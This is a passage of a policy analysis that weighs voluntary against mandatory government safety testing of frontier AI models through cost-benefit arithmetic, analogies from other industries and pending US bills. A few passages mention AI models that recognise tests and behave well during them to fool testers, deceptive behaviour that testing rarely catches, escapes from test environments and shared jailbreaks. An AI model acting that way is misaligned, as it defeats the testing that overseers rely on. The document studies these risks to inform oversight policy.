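Some carmakers would have fitted automatic emergency brakes anyway, because the technology was spreading and safety ratings rewarded it. But the deadline probably made a difference to the slowest carmakers. In the final year, the share of covered vehicles with the brakes rose from 73 to 98 percent at General Motors, from 70 to 96 percent at Porsche, and from 75 to 99 percent at Jaguar Land Rover. General Motors had fitted them to only 6 percent of its vehicles weighing between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds,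 a class the 2023 target didn't cover.

The promise was much weaker on how well the brakes had to work. Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to set minimum performance standards, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) went far beyond what the companies had agreed to:

| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision entirely at up to 62 mph |
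| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles covered by the main deadline | Up to 8,500 pounds | Up to 10,000 pounds |
| Deadline for most companies | August 2023 | September 2029 |
| Penalty for missing it | None | Recalls and fines |

Because carmakers had already made progress, NHTSA assumed in its baseline that every new light vehicle would have automatic braking even without the rule, but with no required level of performance. The agency therefore counted only the benefits of better automatic braking, and the costs it counted were mostly for improved software.

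Even against that baseline, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). It put the cost at about $354 million a year. Without counting the prevented injuries, that is roughly $1 million per life saved, about a tenth of the value that agencies usually place on preventing a death.

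Carmakers thought the rule demanded too much, and their trade association sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the systems in 2025 models still struggled in tests at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since the original rule gave the industry more than five years.

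Carmakers voluntarily put basic automatic emergency braking into nearly all new cars by 2023, while the stronger federal mandate will not apply until 2029 at the earliest. If NHTSA's estimate is right and carmakers would not improve their systems before they had to, delaying the mandate by two years would lead to about 720 more deaths.

In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for self-driving vehicles, partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would take part, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

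### Pipeline cybersecurity after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the security of pipelines as well as airports, relied for years on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. In May 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers in several states faced shortages. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Its chief executive later blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

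Within three weeks, the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to check their defenses against its existing voluntary guidelines. A second order in July required specific protections. The agency could act this fast because a statute lets it issue urgent security orders without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis. The years of voluntary guidance still helped, since they gave the first order a standard to use. But the TSA wrote the second order so quickly that pipeline companies found parts of it unworkable, and a year later the agency gave them more freedom in how to meet its goals.

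### The Consumer Product Safety Act test

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, as amended by Congress in 1981, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandatory one if following the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely.

The act does not define substantial compliance. Legislators explained in 1981 that enough companies should comply to reduce the risk in good time, and that the commission should generally count complying products rather than companies. The commission has expected a high rate of compliance where the harm is severe. In 1999 it issued a mandatory standard for bunk beds, in which small children could become trapped and die, although it estimated that about 90 percent of new beds already followed the voluntary standard.

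The carmakers' braking promise would count as kept, but it would probably be judged inadequate, because a system that only slows a car slightly at city speeds has no effect on many deadly crashes.

The act does not cover catastrophic risk from frontier models, but an agency could use its test. Today's voluntary AI standards and the September 2026 accord would probably fail its adequacy requirement, because none sets a common limit on risk. A developer could follow them all and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A standard that set minimum safeguards and firm limits on dangerous abilities might pass, if experts could agree on one.

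Only a few companies build frontier models, so the accord's six signatures can cover much of the American industry, though Chinese developers have not signed it. Compliance is harder to judge, and the companies have a mixed record on earlier pledges, particularly on protecting model weights.

High compliance may also protect the public less with AI models than with bunk beds, because attackers will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, while parents don't seek out dangerous beds. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, attackers are initially spread evenly across them, and four of the companies add a filter that blocks all misuse. Compliance is 80 percent. If half of the blocked attackers switch to the fifth model, the filters stop only 40 percent of attempts, and if all of them switch, the filters stop none.

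### Where the comparisons fail

Researchers could evaluate these programmes because the harms were frequent. King and Lenox had thousands of emissions reports a year, and they left out accidents because these are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents, but they needed 304 of them over 14 years to get even an uncertain result.

An AI catastrophe might never happen, and if one does, the first might be the worst. Suppose a voluntary programme cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of going ten years without one would be about 95 percent with the programme and 90 percent without it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the programme worked.

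An analyst would have to use indirect measures, such as failed safeguards or escapes from test environments. These are more common than large failures, but a company can fix many small failures without reducing its risk of a large one. BP's Texas City refinery had reduced its rate of minor worker injuries in the years before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

Who bears the harm also varies. A car buyer benefits from better brakes and may pay for them, and a chemical company loses money when its plant explodes. An AI-enabled pandemic would mostly harm people outside the company, as toxic pollution does, and Responsible Care did worst on pollution. Loss of control over a model inside a company's own systems is closer to a plant accident, since the developer would be among the first to suffer.

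Nuclear power may be the closest match, because a few companies also face a small chance of a very large accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between the operators, and that the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when an operator resisted. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. By contrast, AI developers compete fiercely, and CAISI has no power to order a shutdown.

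## How would the options compare with a binding rule under Circular A-4?

The record of voluntary programmes in other industries suggests how far to trust one for AI, but not what it would be worth in dollars. To compare such a programme with a binding rule under Circular A-4, an analyst has to express the costs and benefits of both in dollars a year, measured against the same baseline.

### What counts as a cost

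The main costs are public spending, what developers spend to take part, and delays to new models. For public spending, the analyst also needs OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), which covers federal programmes as well as rules. The Biden administration issued a new version in November 2023, but OMB Director Vought restored the 1992 version on April 8, 2025, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

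Circular A-94 applies to analyses that support starting, renewing or expanding a programme whose effects last three years or more. Agencies must follow it in any analysis they send to OMB to support a budget request or a bill. An analysis supporting a bigger budget for CAISI could therefore come under A-94, even though Executive Order 12866 does not require a comparison before an agency starts voluntary testing.

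Under A-94, analysts value a resource at what it would have produced in its best alternative use, even if the government gets it free. If OpenAI gives CAISI computing time that it could have sold for $2 million, the analyst counts a cost of $2 million. Federal salaries can also understate the cost of expert testers, because someone who earns $180,000 at CAISI might do work worth $500,000 at a company.

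Money that only changes hands is a transfer, and the analyst leaves it out of net benefits. A fine, for example, moves money from a developer to the Treasury without using anything up. If an agency pays $10 million extra for a model whose new safeguard costs the developer $6 million, the cost to society is $6 million and the other $4 million is a transfer. Research grants are mostly costs, because they pay for researchers' time and computing power that could have gone to other work.

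Delay is harder to measure, because a developer's lost sales are a poor measure of society's loss. Suppose a two-week delay costs a developer $96 million in sales. Customers spend $60 million of that with a rival, which is roughly a transfer between companies. No company makes the remaining $36 million in sales, but serving those customers would have cost $16 million in computing power, so the net loss is $20 million. Customers also lose the value they would have got from the better model above its price. If that is worth $30 million, the delay costs society $50 million, about half of the lost sales.

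Taxes cause losses beyond the money they raise. For example, a higher income tax may lead some people to work less, and the government gains nothing from the work they don't do. In 1992, OMB put this "excess burden" at 25 cents per dollar of revenue, based on then-recent studies. Under A-94, agencies leave the burden out of their main analysis of a public investment, but multiply public spending by 1.25 in a supplementary analysis. The burden is zero if users pay for a service through charges that work like market prices.

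### The benefit formula

For testing, the yearly benefit is

*p* × *L* × coverage × detection × correction

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the testing, and *L* is the loss it would cause. Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from developers who take part. Detection is the share of dangerous problems that the tests find, and correction is the share of those problems that developers fix, counting only fixes that last.

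Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot fully offset a low value for another. If tests find 40 percent of the dangerous problems, even full participation and perfect repairs prevent only 40 percent of the expected loss. The formula also omits the benefit to hospitals or banks of an early warning about a model, so an analyst would have to add it separately.

### A worked example with assumed values

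The numbers in this example are assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of the real risk or of any programme's cost.

A hypothetical catastrophe kills 10,000 Americans and does $60 billion of damage. At $14 million per death, the deaths add $140 billion, so *L* is $200 billion. The Department of Transportation (DOT) currently puts this "value of a statistical life" at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

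If *p* is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The table compares two ways of testing for the problems that could cause such losses, each against a baseline with neither.

| | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | $100 million | $120 million |
| Tax burden (25 percent) | $25 million | $30 million |
| Developers' costs, including delay | $25 million | $125 million |
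| Total yearly cost | $150 million | $275 million |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correction | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Yearly benefit | $252 million | $380 million |
| Net benefit | $102 million | $105 million |

The $100 million for voluntary testing is ten times CAISI's present budget. Detection is the same in both columns because making a test compulsory does not make it better at finding problems. The mandate costs developers more because they must do extra paperwork and hold back models until they have fixed the problems testers find.

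The mandate would need a full analysis under Executive Order 12866 even if it cost developers very little, because benefits alone can meet the $100 million test, according to the federal guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis*.

Both options have benefits that exceed their costs, but the mandate's net benefit is $3 million larger. The mandate costs $125 million more than voluntary testing and adds $128 million in benefits.

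Break-even analysis shows how these results depend on *p*. Voluntary testing covers its cost once *p* reaches about 0.30 percent:

$150 million / ($200 billion × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30 percent

The mandate covers its own cost at about 0.36 percent, but it does not overtake voluntary testing until *p* is about 0.49 percent. At that point the extra 12.8 percent of the expected loss that it prevents is worth the extra $125 million:

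$125 million / ($200 billion × 0.128) = 0.49 percent

Between 0.36 and 0.49 percent, the mandate would pass a simple cost-benefit test and still be the wrong choice.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The table below changes one assumption at a time. Net benefits are in millions of dollars a year.

| Assumption | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 102 | 105 |
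| *p* of 0.3 percent | 1 | −47 |
| *p* of 1 percent | 354 | 485 |
| Value of $10 million per death | 52 | 29 |
| Voluntary coverage of 0.5 | −10 | 105 |
| Voluntary correction of 0.5 | 30 | 105 |
| Detection of 0.2 | −24 | −85 |
| Detection of 0.6 | 228 | 295 |
| Mandate costs developers twice as much | 102 | −20 |
| No tax burden on either | 127 | 135 |

A gap of $3 million is far too small to decide between voluntary testing and the mandate, because a small change in the value assigned to each death reverses their ranking. At the $13.2 million per death that DOT used for 2023, voluntary testing would come out about $2 million ahead. At the 2024 value of $13.7 million, the mandate would lead by about $1 million.

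Low coverage reduces the net benefit of voluntary testing but not of the mandate. If developers responsible for half of the risk stay out and costs stay the same, the programme's annual benefit falls to $140 million, $10 million less than its costs. But with fewer companies taking part, developers' total costs might fall from $25 million to about $14 million, and the programme would roughly break even. CAISI could also reduce its own costs by hiring fewer testers.

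The comparison is also sensitive to the correction rate. If developers fixed 71 percent of the problems found instead of 70 percent, voluntary testing would come out slightly ahead of the mandate. Government testers could measure this rate better than most of the other terms because they know which problems they reported and can test the model again. A-94 gives them a reason to do so, since it calls on agencies to plan regular evaluations and discuss the results when they ask for more money.

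Better detection helps both options, but the mandate more, because it finds more problems that some developers would not fix voluntarily. At a detection rate of 0.6, the mandate's lead grows from $3 million to $67 million. At 0.2, neither option is worth its cost, and the mandate has the larger net loss.

How the government funds testing can also change the comparison. If developers paid for mandatory tests through fees and the analyst set the tax burden to zero, the mandate would cost $245 million and lead by $33 million. The fees would not add to the cost to society, because they would only shift the expense from taxpayers to developers. But a compulsory fee may not work like a market price, so OMB might not accept a tax burden of zero.

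### Research that pays off later

Research is harder to compare with testing because the spending comes first and the benefits come years later. Suppose a single outlay of $400 million costs $500 million with the tax burden included, and the research reduces risk only in years 6 to 15.

If the research removed the entire risk in those ten years, it would prevent $1 billion of expected losses a year. The total is worth $5.01 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate and $7.36 billion at 3 percent. To cover its $500 million cost, the research must cut the risk by about 10 percent at the higher rate or 6.8 percent at the lower rate.

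Cordes thought a default discount rate of 3 percent, with a low value of 2 percent and a high value of 4 or 5 percent, would be easier to defend than the 1.7 percent in the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. Across that range, the required cut runs from 6.1 to 8.3 percent. How soon the benefits begin matters about as much as the discount rate. If the ten years of benefits began in year 3 instead of year 6, the required cut at a 7 percent discount rate would fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

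A 10 percent cut would lower the yearly probability of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.45 percent, or by one chance in 2,000. Jones's baseline curve implies that spending a few hundred million dollars would reduce the risk by far less, but that curve is for extinction, a much larger loss than the one in this example.

An agency can compare research with testing by adding up the present value of each option's yearly costs and benefits. At 7 percent, fifteen years of voluntary testing in the example would have a net present value of about $930 million. Research that cut the risk by 20 percent would have a net present value of about $500 million. An agency with enough money could do both, but it could not add the two figures, because voluntary testing would already have prevented a quarter of the expected loss.

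Because less risk would remain, the research would have to cut it by about 13 percent to break even at a 7 percent discount rate, or by 16 percent with mandatory testing in place.

Some research would instead become more valuable with testing. Suppose the $400 million goes to better tests and raises detection from 0.4 to 0.5 in years 6 to 15. Under voluntary testing, that adds $63 million a year, which is worth $315 million today at a 7 percent discount rate and $464 million at 3 percent. The research loses money at either rate. Under the mandate, developers fix more of what the tests find, so the same improvement adds $95 million a year, worth $476 million at 7 percent and $699 million at 3 percent. At 3 percent, the benefits therefore exceed the cost only with the mandate.

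### Why packages matter

A contract condition can raise the value of voluntary testing in a similar way. In the earlier case where coverage is only 0.5, the government adds a procurement condition that requires companies to let CAISI test their models. The condition costs $20 million a year and brings coverage back to 0.9. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Package | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
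|---|---|---|---|
| Contract condition alone | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Voluntary testing alone | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Both together | 170 | 252 | 82 |
| Mandatory testing | 275 | 380 | 105 |

An analyst who judged each option separately would reject the first two, even though together they produce $82 million. The condition achieves nothing if nobody carries out the tests, and the tests lose money if too few developers take part.

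Mandatory testing beats voluntary testing alone by $115 million but beats the package by only $23 million, so an analyst who left out the package would overstate what the mandate adds by $92 million.

If coverage started at 0.9 and the same condition brought in the remaining developers, the pair would net $110 million, slightly more than the mandate. The condition would have to be strong, because a company that has refused to let the government test its models may also be willing to give up federal sales.

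Analysts usually compare packages by ordering them by cost and calculating the incremental net benefit of each step. They should look at the whole list before choosing a package, because a worthwhile step can come after steps that are not. In the table, the first two steps have negative net benefits compared with doing nothing, but the third is worthwhile.

Testing can be absent, voluntary or mandatory, and each of the other three options can be included or left out, which makes 24 combinations before the agency considers different budgets or deadlines. An analyst can reasonably drop most of them and keep those whose parts work better together. For example, a common testing standard can make tests cheaper and their results easier to compare.

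A good package may also include rules for companies outside AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, biosecurity and biology experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law also required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

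Together, the measures removed about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario. An agency comparing AI rules should know how much of that reduction screening alone would achieve, since screening would not delay the release of any model.

### Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is

The 0.5 percent value for *p* is a placeholder. Forecasts of related disasters differ enormously, and most define the disaster differently than the example does.

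The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the baseline chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

A later trial, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference in how many novices completed core laboratory tasks with and without AI models. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters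 then lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

The forecasters' estimates also differed from one another far more than they changed after the trial. Before learning the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. In the worked example, raising *p* from 0.48 to 0.50 percent changes which option wins.

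Estimates from a wider group of experts are higher still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, questioned experts over several rounds. The panel gave each of 18 AI risks, out of 24, more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. Spread evenly over five years, 10 percent is about 2.1 percent a year. An analyst should not add the 18 probabilities together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

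Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built an estimate in steps. The model starts with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would try and how many the authorities would stop. Finally, it estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths. The AI scenario assumes that another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza and that AI also helps to plan attacks.

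In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent without new safeguards. That means about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, or 100 times the expected loss in the worked example. The range for expected deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. A review by six experts and five forecasters with strong track records produced a median of 8,000, compared with Righetti's 14,000.

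Building up *p* from separate scenarios also leaves out any disaster nobody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that insurers and regulators in older industries know at least part of the range of possible accidents, but nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI. The paper proposes that experts systematically invent harmful scenarios before anyone quantifies them. This could reduce the number of disasters left out, though nobody could tell how many were still missing.

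Analysts can also go wrong by using the median forecast, which is what surveys usually report. Under A-94, they should weight each outcome by its probability, which in the worked example means using the average value of *p*. If three equally trusted forecasters say 0.1, 0.3 and 2 percent, the median is 0.3 percent and the average is 0.8 percent. At the median, voluntary testing barely breaks even and the mandate loses $47 million, but at the average both are clearly worthwhile and the mandate's net benefit is about $80 million larger.

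### Failures that happen together

The benefit formula uses one average for detection and another for correction, but two sets of problems with the same averages can still give different results.

Suppose half of the risk comes from software flaws that tests find 60 percent of the time, and developers fix 90 percent of the flaws found. The other half comes from deceptive behavior that tests find 20 percent of the time, and developers fix half of the cases found. The average detection rate is still 40 percent and the average repair rate 70 percent, as in the worked example. But testing and repair would remove 32 percent of the participating developers' risk instead of 28 percent, because the problems easiest to find are also the easiest to fix. Voluntary testing would then have net benefits of $138 million.

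If developers instead fixed half of the flaws and 90 percent of the deceptive behavior, testing would remove only 24 percent of that risk and net $66 million. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating the correction rate only from problems that tests found and giving more weight to the most dangerous ones.

Different safeguards can also fail for the same reason. If a company's own tests and CAISI's tests each miss half of the dangerous models, and the misses are unrelated, a quarter get past both. But a model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could fool both sets of testers. In the worst case, both would miss the same half, and the second set of tests would add nothing. Several similar tests may therefore be worth much less together than their separate values would add up to.

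A shared weakness affects the size of the loss as well as its probability. If one jailbreak works on every company's model, attackers can use all the models at once. Hospitals in different states that expected to help one another might then all be under attack at the same time. An analyst who assumed that companies' failures were independent would underestimate the chance of such a disaster.

### Losses abroad

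Because the 2003 Circular keeps foreign effects separate, the main result can differ greatly from the worldwide one. For example, if Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 480 would be in the United States. Valued at $14 million each, those deaths would add $6.7 billion a year, still nearly seven times the expected loss in the worked example.

Americans may also be willing to pay to prevent harm to people in other countries. Cordes suggested that agencies show a range of values for effects abroad, with the full amount at the upper end and a lower figure reflecting what Americans would pay. If the catastrophe in the worked example also did $200 billion of harm abroad, and Americans valued preventing it at 25 cents on the dollar, the expected loss would rise to $1.25 billion a year. The mandate's advantage over voluntary testing would grow from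 $3 million to $35 million.

Foreign costs belong in the same separate account as foreign benefits. A two-week delay to an American model would also affect customers in Europe and Asia, so an analyst who counted only the foreign lives saved would make the mandate look better than it is.

### Losses too large to price

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. Few of the people who would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death could pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. If an analyst applied the full $14.2 million to all 340 million Americans, the loss would be about $4,800 trillion, more than 150 times the country's yearly output.

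Other methods produce very different estimates. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a calculation by Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, who valued human extinction at $600 trillion by assuming $50,000 per life. DOT's value for one life is 284 times that amount. The paper averages figures like Posner's with those from a second method, which counts everything people own as lost.

If extinction is valued as a loss of $600 trillion, voluntary testing as effective as in the worked example would break even at a yearly extinction risk of about one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from one in ten million, so almost any measure that someone believed might help would pass the calculation. A critic could also use the calculation against the same measures, for example by arguing that a mandate would let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. If that raised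 the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million, it would count as a cost of $600 million, more than twice the mandate's other costs combined.

Average losses also don't account for how much people dislike very large ones. A 0.5 percent chance of losing $200 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay more to avoid the first. A-94 illustrates this with someone who values a 50-50 chance of winning $100 or nothing at only $45.

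The effect can be very large where extinction is possible. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. It finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would still develop the technology only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent.

Some legal scholars disagree about whether cost-benefit analysis should decide such cases. John McGinnis uses it to argue that the case against current regulation of AI for existential risks is overwhelming, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. But according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and wants regulators to find the cheapest way to achieve it.

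A-94 allows that kind of comparison, called cost-effectiveness analysis, when the government has already decided on a goal or cannot put a dollar value on the benefits. Suppose Congress wanted testing to remove at least a fifth of the risk. In the worked example, voluntary testing would remove 25 percent and cost $125 million a year less than the mandate. If Congress wanted to remove at least a third, only the mandate would be enough, because it would remove 38 percent. The analyst would no longer need to know *p* or *L*, but Congress would have to decide how much risk to remove without knowing what the reduction was worth.

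## When would a binding rule come out ahead?

In the worked example, mandatory and voluntary testing come out almost equal. Politicians and AI executives who argue about binding rules rarely put numbers on their claims, but most of their disagreements are about parts of that comparison: which developers take part, what they fix, how long a programme lasts, and how much it costs to make testing mandatory.

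### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft also contained the three-year bar on state AI laws, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

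Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act. Three of the six are Republicans and three are Democrats. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model |
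| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an independent audit every year |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed private verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

The July bill would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers, but private verifiers would do the work instead of CAISI. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and $10 million a day for defying an emergency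 order.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

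Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, but it would let states adopt stricter rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as SB 53.

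Any bill Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. After the election, the news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Does the government know enough?

A government that acts early may write bad rules because it has little information, and one that waits may act too late. *Radical Optionality* calls this a dilemma for any technology that moves as fast as AI. Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if experts don't work out better ones first.

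This argument is much stronger against some duties than others. A rule that prescribed a particular filter could be out of date within months. Officials need far less technical knowledge to require incident reports or access for testers, and those duties would give them the information they lack. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its incidents, the government lacks information partly because it left disclosure to companies.

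The FRONTIER Act contains duties of both kinds. Its reporting rules could work even if officials understood little about a model. Verifiers would have a harder job, because they must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of a single kind of catastrophe differed by a factor of 200, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

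Voluntary schemes do start faster. Officials finished the EO 14409 framework about two months after Trump ordered it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write its main rules, including those for licensing verifiers. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy called the seven weeks from draft to bill "astounding" for Congress. But Trahan was still revising the bill four months later.

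A statute is also harder to adjust. The July bill would let the department raise the size thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a cheaper training method let a small company build a dangerous model, Congress might have to amend the law.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has another objection. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act partly address this objection, since a start-up would escape the costliest duties. But under those thresholds, a company that spent $5 billion on research before earning any revenue would not even need a safety framework.

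Large developers could still capture the system by weakening it. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would choose and presumably pay their own verifiers, and the GAO would report every year on whether those verifiers are independent of the industry. Voluntary standards that companies write among themselves carry the same risk.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei is the most prominent industry supporter of binding rules. In June 2026 he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", with a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November outline, set out by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five parts:

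- Developers assess their models' risks.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government can slow the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

He opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". His main argument for a law is that competition can push every company to take more risk. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The short period fits his argument, since a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals a 90-day advantage.

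If several leading companies want to slow down, a law could help them do it at less cost to each. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI has also expressed interest in pacing. But companies that sincerely want to slow down can still disagree about which rule to adopt.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics want it to go further. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, even the best domestic rule would leave much of the risk in place.

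The political scientist David Karpf doubts that the AI industry can restrain itself. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious penalties back them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, takes a similar view: "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

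### How much voluntary testing has to achieve

Coverage multiplied by the correction rate gives the share of detectable risk that testing removes. In the worked example it is 63 percent for voluntary testing (0.9 × 0.7) and 95 percent for the mandate. If *m* is the voluntary share, the mandate comes out ahead when

*p* × *L* × detection × (0.95 − *m*) > extra cost of the mandate

The table keeps the loss at $200 billion and detection at 0.4. Each cell shows the value of *m* below which the mandate is the better option.

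| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Mandate costs $60 million more | $125 million more | $250 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 70% | 43% | Never |
| 0.5% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 1% | 88% | 79% | 64% |

A binding rule comes out ahead if a catastrophe is fairly likely and making testing mandatory costs little, unless voluntary testing is nearly perfect. A mediocre voluntary programme can be the better choice if the mandate is expensive.

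**Coverage.** A developer usually knows more about its model than outsiders do, and one that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out of voluntary testing. But the leading American developers have mostly taken part so far, even if they sometimes withhold a model from testers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in Britain.

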